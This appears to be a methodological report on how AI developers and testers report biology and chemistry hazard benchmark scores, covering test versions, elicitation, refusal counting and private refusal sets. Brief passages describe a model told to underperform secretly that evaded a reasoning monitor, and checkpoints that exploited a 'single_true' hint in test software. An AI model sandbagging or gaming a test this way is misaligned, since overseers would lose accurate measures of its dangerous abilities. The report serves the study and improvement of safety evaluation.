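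xAI's human baselines are harder to interpret. The Grok 4.1 card has a column of them, with 0.61 for WMDP-Bio and 0.43 for WMDP-Chem, and xAI cites five papers for the column as a whole without matching them to the tests. A score of 43% is low for experts on a test where guessing gives 25%, and a reader would want to know whether they were chemists. xAI does warn that such baselines probably underestimate experts who know a particular question's subject well.

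In the next card, xAI wrongly states that Grok 4.20 performs worse than humans on Cloning Scenarios. The card's own table gives the model 0.67 and humans 0.60. The sentence is almost identical to a correct one in the Grok 4.1 card, so somebody probably copied it without checking it against the new results. The 2026 cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 have no human scores for any biology or chemistry test.

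### Changing a test without losing the comparison

Developers have good reasons to change their tests. Multiple-choice ProtocolQA provides little information about a model that already matches the experts. OpenAI thinks two of the four tests it uses to judge whether a model could help a novice may be saturated, and it is considering retiring both. Open-ended ProtocolQA is the only one of the four on which Astra stayed below the threshold. SecureBio's strict rule for VCT also leaves more room for high scores to rise than single-select does.

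Changing a test's version is mainly a problem for outsiders. A company can run its older models on the new version, but everyone else has only the published scores and can't compare the old ones with the new ones. Comparing different companies' scores also becomes harder unless they all switch versions at the same time.

The harder versions are still worth having, because saturated scores are easy to compare but the comparison isn't informative. Developers should explain any change they make to a test. Reed and colleagues credit OpenAI with describing its modification of ProtocolQA very clearly in the o3 card, and fault it for not doing the same for VCT. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method at the time, which is a fair excuse for OpenAI in 2025 but not for a developer writing a card in 2026.

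Developers could also run the same models on the old and new versions of a test and publish both results. This takes little effort when a computer does the grading. SecureBio did this with Astra, which scored 57.8% on VCT and 57.7% on VCT-v2. Similarly, when OpenAI replaced two tests of protein and DNA design, it reported scores on the old tests a final time alongside the new ones.

However, one model's results are not enough to establish how scores on two versions of a test relate. Scores on the two versions of VCT differ by 15 points for o3, but applying that difference to o1 would overestimate its multiple-response score by nine points.

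## Model versions, tools and effort settings

Two companies could ask the same questions and score the answers by the same rule but still publish scores that aren't comparable, because each chooses which version of its model to test and how much help to give it.

### Which version the score belongs to

In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the original in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI calls them the August and July versions. A score labeled only "GPT-5.6 Sol" could be for either version.

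The two versions seem about equally good at biology. On open-ended ProtocolQA, the August version scored 44.1% and the July version 43.5%, a difference of less than one question in 108. The August version did slightly worse on designing DNA sequences (12.6% against 13.7%) and on picking out proteins that bind to a target (5.3% against 7.6%), but both drops could be due to chance.

OpenAI did not run a third design test, on predicting which altered virus shells will package successfully, for the August version. It decides whether a model has reached Critical, its most serious risk level, by the majority of the three test results, and two were already below their thresholds. Skipping the third was a reasonable way to save work, but anyone who wants the August version's score has to assume that the July score still applies.

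Updates can change a model's behaviour much more than its ability. In the same document, OpenAI reports that the original GPT-5.5 Instant avoided producing disallowed gore 60% of the time on a set of difficult conversations. This rose to 80% after an update in May and 83% after another in June. Since refusals can lower a score on a hazard test, an update that only makes a model more cautious can look like a loss of knowledge.

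The scores of older models can change too. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra card that the comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and may differ from those published at launch. Using later versions keeps the comparison relevant to what people can use today. But when an old model's score changes from one card to the next, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or the test.

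Outside testers usually see a model before its release. SecureBio had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and ran its question tests on the newer one. It had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and published results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". SecureBio worded this carefully because a tester working before release has to trust the developer about how close a checkpoint is to the final product.

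McCaslin and colleagues note that earlier checkpoints can differ substantially from the deployed model and are often less capable. A score from an early checkpoint is therefore more likely to understate the released model's ability than to overstate it. Testing the final deployed checkpoint, as xAI did for Grok 4.6, avoids this problem, but only until the company updates the model.

### Helpful-only versions

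A helpful-only version is supposed to show what someone could get from a model if its safeguards failed, not what an ordinary user would get. It should score at least as well as the released version, since it doesn't refuse to answer.

Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always raise its scores. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that the extra training used to make a helpful-only version can damage the model's abilities. The difference could also be due to chance, but OpenAI has since had mixed results with a newer model.

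For Astra, OpenAI ran both versions on three prediction tests built from unpublished laboratory data:

| Test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How mutations affect a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which mammals' cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 |

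The helpful-only version did better on two tests and worse on one. For the protein test, OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores in its table. This makes sense if the goal is to measure what the model can do, because the ordinary version's success is evidence of ability even if the helpful-only version fails. But it gives the model a small advantage over a model tested only once, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

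Comparisons that mix model versions can show a false improvement. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, a model tries to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. OpenAI reports that the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 85% of the original tools' performance, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5. But SecureBio reports 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently for the launch candidate. If so, the launch candidate did no better than GPT-5.5 on this test.

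OpenAI's comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on evading DNA-synthesis screening is fairer because it uses helpful-only versions of both models. Astra scored 0.728 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.726. OpenAI correctly calls Astra's result "a new high", but a gain of 0.002 is not evidence of progress.

### How testers bring out a model's ability

Scores depend on the prompt as well as the model version. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on 400 WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A real safety test would not include that instruction, but the experiment shows that a prompt can change a score by about 16 percentage points without changing what the model knows.

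Many models have several reasoning effort settings, and some products also work on a problem along several lines in parallel. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 card that gpt-5-thinking-pro is the ordinary thinking model run this way.

Extra computing sometimes raises scores by several points. In April, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on World Class Bio, its test of rare expert knowledge, while the standard GPT-5.2 scored 56.2%. The Pro score has a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger than seven points. The benefit is less clear on other tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5% on DNA design, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.5, but 0% on the protein-binding test, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%.

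The tester may also supply tools, such as web search, a programming environment or specialised biology software. Small changes in these tools are easy to miss. OpenAI's July card says the virus-shell test gave the model 1,000 sequences to predict and a computer with a graphics processor, which speeds up machine learning. The September card describes 1,100 sequences and an ordinary processor. In September, OpenAI compared Astra's 0.528 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529, the same figure it published for Sol in July. Unless one of the descriptions is wrong, the two models were tested with different hardware and questions.

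A strict harness can mark a good answer as a failure. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 tasks such as programming a laboratory robot, the model reasoned well but sometimes submitted Python code with indentation errors. A harness that checked the code first and sent it back for correction would probably have raised the score. Developers usually know best which harness suits their model. OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a guide to setting up Codex along with access to GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

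Finally, the tester decides how many attempts to allow and whether to report the average or the best. Suppose a model always answers half of the questions correctly and has a 10% chance on each of the others. Its average score is 55%. If a question counts as solved when any of four attempts succeeds, the expected score is

50% + 50% × (1 − 0.9⁴) ≈ 67%

The model is no more capable, but it scores twelve points higher.

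SecureBio averages at least ten runs on its question tests. OpenAI's recent ProtocolQA scores look like averages of three runs. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol got 44.14% and Astra got 41.36%, which correspond to 143 and 134 correct answers out of 324, the total for three runs of 108 questions. A single run of 108 questions marked right or wrong could not produce either percentage. OpenAI's protein-binding test instead allows four attempts. Irregular's cybersecurity evaluation, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also uses the best result, reporting the success rate of whichever harness worked best.

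A model's best score over several attempts is more useful than its average if the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run the code and try again, but someone with a failed virology experiment may need days to test a suggestion, so the average is closer to that person's experience. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of good reporting in which the tester generates five answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is a fair way to look for the limits of a model's ability, but an attacker wouldn't have the answer key needed to pick out the best answer.

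### Why a score is a lower bound

A correct answer is evidence that the model can produce it, but a wrong answer may result from the model's limits or from how it was tested. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on capability because more prompting, further training, longer runs or different software might produce higher scores.

Let A be the score a model would get with the best possible elicitation, S the published score and g the gap between them, which can't be negative. Then A = S + g, and for two models

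A₁ − A₂ = (S₁ − S₂) + (g₁ − g₂)

A model with a lower published score may be more capable than one with a higher score. Suppose one model scores 60% and another 55%, but better elicitation would raise the first to 62% and the second to 65%. Published scores can rank two models only if there is reason to think that the difference between their potential gains from better elicitation is smaller than the difference in their scores. One tester using the same well-designed set-up for both models provides such a reason, although a set-up can still suit one model better than the other.

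In the August update, OpenAI also says it tests at maximum effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This seems to contradict the statement about lower bounds a few pages later, but the two are compatible if "upper bound" means the best result among the available effort settings. The model might still do better with other tools or training.

A lower bound on a model's ability is better for showing that the model has passed a threshold than for ruling out a danger. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded three of the four thresholds OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could meaningfully help a novice, and better elicitation would only have strengthened that conclusion. But OpenAI also decided that the model was not at the Critical level, because it fell short on all three relevant tests. A better harness seems very unlikely to have changed the result on DNA design, where the model scored 13.7% against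 a threshold of 90%. The quality of elicitation matters much more on the virus-shell test, where the model scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600.

The gap could also arise if a model deliberately underperformed. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on WMDP and hide the fact, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra had deliberately gotten wrong. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming. Astra was following instructions, so the result isn't evidence that it underperforms on its own.

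Scores usually understate ability, but they can overstate it when a model guesses correctly, remembers an answer from its training data or finds a hint in the test software. OpenAI's protein-binding test gives the model five candidate proteins without revealing that only one binds. Some interim checkpoints worked this out from an identifier in the software that included the phrase "single_true".

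With that hint, a model with no knowledge of biology could pick the right protein 20% of the time by guessing at random. If naming the binder is enough to pass, it would succeed at least once in four independent attempts 59% of the time, nearly twice OpenAI's threshold of 30%. Astra scored 0.0%, so the hint didn't inflate its final result. OpenAI cites this problem as one reason for retiring the test.

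### GPT-5.6 Sol inside and outside Codex

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful check on how much the harness matters for question tests. Its main chart for World Class Bio features the score inside Codex, and a footnote gives three scores without it. OpenAI published its own summaries of SecureBio's results in July and September, with slightly different figures:

| SecureBio test | Without Codex (SecureBio) | Strongest configuration (OpenAI, July) | Comparison figure (OpenAI, September) |
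|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | about 54% | 53.5% | – |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 60% | 60.0% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | – | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| World Class Bio | 68% | 68.3% | 67.6% |

SecureBio's summary doesn't give the matching Codex scores for VCT or the molecular biology test. If "strongest reported configurations" covers the runs inside Codex, OpenAI's July figures imply that those runs scored at most 53.5% on VCT and 60.0% on molecular biology. The model scored about the same without Codex, so Codex would have added less than a point on any of the three tests and could have lowered the score on two of them.

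This result is to be expected, because Codex helps a model write and run code over a long session, and answering a multiple-response question about a failed virus culture requires little of that work. The result doesn't carry over to tasks that do require it, such as rebuilding a biological AI tool.

The 1.9-point difference on the pathogen test probably comes from the choice of version. In July OpenAI reported the best result from either GPT-5.6 Sol or its helpful-only version. SecureBio reports that the launch candidate set records on the other three tests but not on this one, so the 68.4% may well belong to the helpful-only version and the 66.5% to the launch candidate. Both figures are valid, but if a rival developer tested only one version, its score should be compared with the 66.5%.

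### Two World Class Bio scores for GPT-5.5

OpenAI's July card gives GPT-5.5's score on World Class Bio as 59.7%, 6.5 points above the 53.2% that SecureBio measured in April. The increase is equivalent to about six of the 96 questions, and neither SecureBio's summary nor OpenAI's card explains it.

Variation between runs is too small to explain the difference, since SecureBio's margin in April was 0.6 points. Refusals aren't enough either. The April checkpoint refused 4.9% of the time, and even if it had answered all of those questions correctly, its score would have reached only 58.1%. Low effort is an unlikely cause because SecureBio had already used the "xhigh" setting, and Codex made no visible difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same test.

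That leaves two main explanations. SecureBio may have retested GPT-5.5 after its release, using a better version than the April checkpoint. Or it may have changed how it grades the test's free-text answers, which are scored against a rubric of things an answer must and must not include. The change of version seems more likely, because the April report was explicitly about a pre-release model. New scores for an older model such as GPT-5.4 would help show which explanation is right, since a change in grading would probably have affected those scores too.

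GPT-5.6 Sol's gain over GPT-5.5 is about nine points with the later GPT-5.5 figure and fifteen with the earlier one. In April, SecureBio also scored GPT-5.5 four points below GPT-5.4, which got 57.2% on the questions it didn't refuse. The later figure puts GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.4. If SecureBio's grading didn't change, the April scores ranked the released versions of the two models in the wrong order.

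### The charge of under-elicitation

Critics of developers' safety tests suspect that companies don't try hard enough to elicit dangerous abilities, so their models look safer than they are. McCaslin and colleagues, drawing on work by Adler and by Bowen and others, note that readers often can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model, weak elicitation or safeguards that nobody seriously tried to get around. They also cite a 2023 finding by Davidson and others that a single technique, such as training a model to use tools, could raise its benchmark scores enough to rival those of a much larger model.

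Developers have an incentive not to raise their scores on virology tests, since a low score may save them from having to add expensive safeguards. They probably put more effort into coding tests, where a low score loses them customers.

The evidence that OpenAI does this deliberately is weak. It already treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High risk in biology, so it gains little by understating the model's virology score. It tested the August version at maximum effort and gave SecureBio suggestions for getting the best performance from the July version. It also ran GPT-5's biology tests on the parallel-computing setting, because the score on the ordinary setting was close to the High threshold and extra computing might have raised it. Lack of time is a more plausible cause of weak elicitation than bad faith, because companies and outside testers have to work quickly before a release.

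The concern is more serious when a company uses low scores to argue that it doesn't need stronger safeguards, or when it sells a more powerful configuration than the one it tests. Grok 4.20 could run as one agent or as several working together. xAI (2026) tested it with a single agent unless otherwise stated, so its VCT score of 0.54 presumably describes the weaker mode. The multi-agent mode might not have scored higher on VCT, but xAI could have run the test in that mode to find out.

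Question tests are probably less likely to understate what today's models can do than they were for the models Davidson and others studied. Today's models already reason step by step and know how to use tools, and a different harness barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. The risk is greater on long tasks with many tools. Even on question tests, though, a seven-point gain like GPT-5.2 Pro's would be enough to change many rankings.

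Companies have some good reasons to say little about their methods. A detailed account of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help an attacker do the same, and some techniques are commercially valuable. McCaslin and colleagues accept both reasons and would let a company leave out sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for them in the published document.

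These reasons don't apply to most of the settings that affect a comparison, because an attacker learns nothing useful from the effort level, the list of ordinary tools or the number of runs. Yet OpenAI's July, August and September cards all introduce their results with the same general statement, that the company tested "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant" (scaffolding is another word for a harness). The cards list the tools for some of the design tests, but they don't state which elicitation methods OpenAI used for the virology questions.

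## How refusals are counted

When a model refuses a test question, the tester doesn't learn whether the model knows the answer but still has to decide how to score the refusal. Testers do this differently, and on one of OpenAI's tests the choice changes a score by 27 points.

### Three treatments

Suppose a model refuses 20 questions on a 100-question test and gets 48 of the other 80 right.

If the tester counts refusals as wrong, the score is 48%. This measures how often a user gets a correct answer with the safeguards working, so of the three scores it best reflects the risk from ordinary access. It is a poor measure of the model's knowledge, because extra refusals alone can lower it.

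If the tester leaves out the refused questions, the score is 48 out of 80, or 60%. SecureBio calls this the refusal-corrected score. It measures the model's ability on the questions it answered, but it may misstate the model's ability on the whole test, because those 80 questions aren't a random sample. It also overstates what an ordinary user gets.

The tester can also run a helpful-only version of the model, which might answer all 100 questions and score 57%. That score comes closest to measuring the model's underlying ability, but it overstates the risk from the released model as long as the safeguards hold.

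SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which refusals changed without any change to the underlying model. SecureBio tested several variants of one checkpoint with different safeguards. An early variant rarely refused a task about DNA-synthesis screening when OpenAI's biological content filter was off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A tester who counted refusals as wrong answers would have recorded a sharp drop in ability within two weeks.

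### The range of possible scores

Let a be the model's accuracy on the questions it answered and r the share it refused. If refusals earn no marks, the score with refusals counted as wrong is a(1 − r). Had the model answered everything, it might have got all the refused questions wrong or all of them right, so its accuracy on the full test lies between

a(1 − r) and a(1 − r) + r

The width of this range is r, the refused share. In the example, the range runs from 48% to 68%. When a model refuses nothing, the range shrinks to a single score, as with GPT-5.5's 52.0% on VCT.

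World Class Bio is a harder case. In April 2026, SecureBio reported a refusal-corrected score of 63.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, ten points above the 53.2% it measured for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.2 Pro had refused about 16% of the test:

0.632 × 0.84 ≈ 0.53

0.53 + 0.16 = 0.69

| Model | Published score | Refused | Range for the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 63.2% | about 16% | 53% to 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2% | about 16% | 48% to 64% |
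| GPT-5.2 | 56.2% | about 16% | 47% to 63% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 53.2% | 4.9% | 51% to 58% |

SecureBio doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.5's score of 53.2% leaves out refusals, so the model's range covers both possibilities. All four ranges overlap, so these figures don't show that any of the older models was better than GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.2 Pro would probably have scored above 53.2% if it had answered every question, because to fall that low it would have had to fail almost every question it refused. But the 3.8-point margin of error on its score widens its possible range to roughly 50% to 72%. GPT-5.4 would have needed to get about a third of its refused questions right to match 53.2%, and it got 57% of the others right.

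SecureBio could probably narrow these ranges with data it already has. It runs each question at least ten times, and a model may refuse a question in some runs and answer it in others. The answered runs are evidence of what the model knows, so that evidence is missing only for questions the model refused every time.

### Which questions the model refuses

A refusal-corrected score is a fair estimate for the whole test only if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest. Suppose a model would get 70% of 70 easier questions right and 40% of 30 harder ones, for a true score of 61%. If it refuses the 30 harder questions, its refusal-corrected score is 70%. If it refuses 30 of the easier ones instead, the score is 57%.

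Models tend to refuse questions that look hazardous, and these could be harder or easier than the others. Either way, the refusal-corrected score leaves out much of what a hazard test is meant to measure.

The problem is most serious on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of questions about laboratory work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused 0.1% of the questions. The only models with higher refusal-corrected scores were GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90%.

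If GPT-5.4 got 65% of its answered questions right, its accuracy on the full test could be anywhere from 42% to 77%, depending on how it would have done on the questions it refused. Opus 4's accuracy could be anywhere from below 10% to above 90%, so its high score on the few questions it answered is almost useless for ranking it. In its charts, SecureBio fades the results of models that refused more than a quarter of a test and adds a warning sign to those that refused more than 90%.

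The gap between GPT-5.4's 35% and GPT-5.5's 0.1% may come mostly from OpenAI's content filter rather than from the models. SecureBio warns that on a separate test of refusals, GPT-5.4's figure included the filter and GPT-5.5's did not. That may also be true of these figures.

Models from different companies also refuse different kinds of questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) compared the refusals of 52 models on the same biology prompts. The models differed mainly in how often they refused, but Anthropic's were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Two companies' refusal-corrected scores can therefore be based on noticeably different sets of questions from the same test.

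A tester can remove this difference by scoring both models on only the questions that both answered. SecureBio already compares models with human experts in a similar way. This comparison would be fair on those questions, but it would leave out any question that either model refused.

### Why a refusal can earn marks

The formula assumes that a refusal earns nothing, which is often untrue on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of its attempts at one SecureBio design task, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. On several tasks in the protein-design test ABLE, its accuracy was higher than the share of runs without a refusal, which would be impossible if every refusal scored zero. On one ABLE task, every run contained a refusal and the model still earned marks.

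A reply can count as a refusal and still earn marks because the tester judges separately whether the model said it was declining the request and whether the reply contains items on the marking scheme. The model may decline, turn to a safer related topic, and mention some of those items along the way.

A run that contains a refusal can still earn marks for help the model gave. Excluding such runs discards those marks, and if every run contains a refusal, no runs are left to average. Scoring all refusals as zero, as SecureBio does in one of its two sets of results for the design tasks, also understates the help the user received. A refusal rate can likewise include requests on which the model gave some help.

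### OpenAI's refusal-adjusted scores

For some tests, OpenAI publishes a "refusal-adjusted" score, which counts every refusal as a success and which OpenAI treats as a conservative upper bound. This score is the top of the range given by the formula, and the ordinary score is the bottom. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports both scores for its four tests that measure help to novices.

An outsider can calculate the refusal-corrected score from these two numbers. If refusals earned no marks, the difference between the two numbers is the share of questions refused. Dividing the ordinary score by the share answered then gives accuracy on the answered questions. For virology, the refused share is 63.1% − 55.8% = 7.3%, so the refusal-corrected score is 55.8% / 0.927 ≈ 60.2%.

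| Test | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as right | Refused (calculated) | Refusal-corrected (calculated) | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 7.3% | 60.2% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 43.1% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.4% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 15.0% | 57.0% | 36.4% |

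On three of the tests, refusals don't affect whether Astra passes the threshold. They do affect it on the tacit-knowledge test, a set of 60 four-option questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in writing. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. To reach 80%, Astra would need to answer ten of the 16 refused questions correctly. Random guessing would get about four of them right, bringing the score to 70%. Astra was right on 38 of the 44 questions it answered, so it would probably pass if it answered the rest, unless the refused questions are much harder.

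A refusal-adjusted score suits a company deciding whether to apply stronger safeguards, because it is unlikely to miss a dangerous ability. But it is a bad way to compare models, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some tests, and attributes the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. The outside LessWrong commentary *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* also concludes that the few large jumps are probably artifacts of the adjustment.

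OpenAI's card now contains three virology scores for Astra: 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong, 63.1% with refusals counted as right, and SecureBio's 57.8%, which is corrected for refusals. The fair comparison for SecureBio's figure is the calculated 60.2%. The remaining 2.4-point difference could come from the prompts, the settings or chance.

OpenAI quotes SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores without giving the share of questions each model refused, so readers of the card can't calculate the range of possible scores on the full test. On World Class Bio, for example, Astra scored 61.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%. If Sol refused nothing, Astra could have matched it on the full test only if it refused at least 16% of the questions and knew the answers to all of those. That seems unlikely, but readers can't rule it out without the refusal figures.

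For the tests of its Critical risk level, OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only version, because it has trained its ordinary models to refuse much of that work. OpenAI therefore handles refusals differently across tests within a single card. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) also separates the biology tests for the two risk levels, but that alone doesn't establish that OpenAI still counts refusals in the same way.

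### Tests of refusal

Refusals in an ability test hide some of the ability the tester wants to measure. A refusal test measures whether a model declines dangerous requests, so declining one counts as a correct response.

BioTIER, from SecureBio, has 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with PhDs. SecureBio thinks a model should refuse 398 of them when the request comes from a member of the public. Of these, 249 concern the narrow set of topics with the most catastrophic potential. The other 149 concern research with both beneficial and harmful uses, and SecureBio would let models answer these for verified researchers. The remaining 144 prompts are harmless, though some are close to dangerous subjects, and a model should answer them all.

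Marshall and colleagues gave each model every prompt ten times. If the developer's filter blocked the request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three AI graders voted on whether the reply contained the substance of what the user had asked for. A partial answer with warnings counted as an answer, and a generic reply that avoided the substance counted as a refusal.

SecureBio uses nearly the opposite rule in one of its ability tests, where a partial answer that cites safety concerns counts as a refusal. The BioTIER rule avoids overstating how safe a model is, while this one avoids mistaking reluctance for ignorance. Because the rules differ, refusal rates from the two tests can't be compared, even though SecureBio runs both.

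Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the dangerous prompts. Sonnet 4.6 also answered the smallest share of harmless prompts, 76.3%, while most models answered more than 98%. A model could score perfectly on the dangerous prompts by refusing everything, so the two results are informative only together. SecureBio later found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, which makes it more permissive than the best Claude models on both kinds of prompts.

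BioTIER scores also depend on the date. Marshall and colleagues first tested most of their models in the spring and repeated the test on four of them on 2 July 2026, with the same prompts and grading:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first run | Dangerous prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

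SecureBio now repeats the BioTIER test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) includes an Anthropic model whose score on the harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes such shifts to developers changing the safeguards around their models.

BioTIER doesn't measure whether an answer is accurate or useful. A weak model that responds to every dangerous request with nonsense would get the worst possible refusal score and give an attacker very little help. BioTIER also doesn't test attempts to defeat the safeguards, long conversations or languages other than English.

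Multiplying the share of dangerous BioTIER prompts a model answers by its VCT score does not show how often it gives correct dangerous help, because the tests use different questions and SecureBio ran VCT with the content filter off. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34% of the dangerous BioTIER prompts and scored about 54% on VCT, but this does not mean that it gives correct dangerous help 18% of the time. With the filter off, GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, while the public version of GPT-5.5 refused more than half of BioTIER's dangerous prompts.

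### Private refusal sets

xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused 100% of the dangerous requests in two internal sets, Autointent-Bio and Autointent-Chem. This doesn't show that Grok 4.6 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, with its 66% on BioTIER, because almost everything about the tests may differ.

The prompts may be much easier to recognise as dangerous. On BioUseBench, another of its internal sets, xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most severe dual-use requests, so the same model's refusal rate differs by nine percentage points between xAI's own tests. Scores also depend on which topics a set covers. Marshall and colleagues found one dangerous topic that most models never refused to discuss. For each of the four most cautious models, it accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts the model wrongly answered. A private set that omitted the topic would give all of these models higher scores.

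Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. A developer's private test set presumably measures how well a model follows that developer's policy, whereas BioTIER measures how well it follows SecureBio's. A company that lets its model answer some dual-use questions from the public would score lower on BioTIER even if its safeguards worked as intended.

xAI doesn't give the size of its sets. Its previous model, Grok 4.5, refused 97.9% of the biology requests and 96.7% of the chemistry ones, and the smallest sets that could produce those percentages in a single run have 47 and 30 dangerous requests. With no failures in n attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be 6% for biology and 10% for chemistry if the sets were that small. They may be much larger, in which case the perfect scores mean more.

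The Autointent sets include harmless requests, but xAI publishes only the share of dangerous ones refused. For its main cybersecurity refusal test, the same card reports results for both dual-use and harmless requests. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the dual-use requests and refused none of the harmless ones. Publishing the share of harmless requests refused for biology would show whether the model refuses too much.

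Using a shared test solves only some of these problems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts and ranked second of 13 models. At least fifteen of the 52 models in Marshall and colleagues' study refused a larger share. The other 12 models in Beam's ranking all answered at least 97.7% of the harmless prompts, so they presumably did not include the cautious Claude models that lead SecureBio's ranking. Beam's percentage is easier to interpret than its rank, and is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 66%.

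### Refusals in other developers' ability scores

xAI says it turned off production safeguards for Grok 4.6's biology and chemistry tests. This could mean that it tested a helpful-only version, or that it removed only the filters and instructions around the model and kept the model's learned refusals. The same part of the card includes BioUseBench with no stated exception, yet Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of that benchmark's hardest requests. Either xAI left the safeguards on for BioUseBench without saying so, or the model still refuses with them off.

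If learned refusals remained, Grok 4.6 may have declined to answer some of the VCT questions it missed, and its 67.4% would understate its ability. xAI doesn't report how many VCT questions the model refused or how it would mark refusals, although McCaslin and colleagues recommend disclosing the number where refusals affect a result. Elsewhere in the card, xAI does report that GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of 29 tasks on a test of AI engineering, and it leaves those tasks out of that model's score.

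xAI's Biosecurity VCT is harder still to interpret. The company combines questions the model should answer with questions it should refuse into one accuracy score, which rose from 44.1% for Grok 4.5 to 47.8% for Grok 4.6. The newer model may know more virology, or it may just be better at refusing. Separate scores for the two groups would distinguish these explanations.

How refusals are counted probably matters most for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth of BioTIER's harmless prompts, so it could refuse a large part of a biology test that an outsider ran through the public service. Marshall and colleagues report Anthropic's view that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7 in abilities relevant to biological risk. That judgement is about the model's helpful-only ability, so it can't be checked against a score that counts refusals as wrong.

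Refusals used to affect Google's scores much less. Its Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, so they probably refused few questions on milder tests such as VCT. By July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused far more, and almost all of those refusals came from a filter outside the model. Google can switch that filter off for its own tests, but outside testers using the public service can't, so they could measure a lower score for the same model.

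## Which results are published, left out or dropped

Readers can allow for differences in format, model version and refusals only when two companies have published scores on the same test, which is rare. VCT is the only test of hazardous biological ability that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all report in their recent cards, and most of their other results come from tests that only one company uses.

### What the newest cards contain

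Where this table says "not checked", the developer may still have published a result. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers may well report some of these tests for their newest models.

| Developer and model | Shared tests | Other tests | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | VCT, open-ended ProtocolQA | Two sets on practical laboratory know-how, four prediction tests built on laboratory data, two design tests due for retirement, SecureBio's own tests | No separate test |
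| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | VCT | Two long virology tasks, evasion of DNA-synthesis screening, RNA design, virus-shell prediction, expert red-teaming, a team exercise | Ratings by three experts |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Not checked | A team exercise; others not checked | Not checked |
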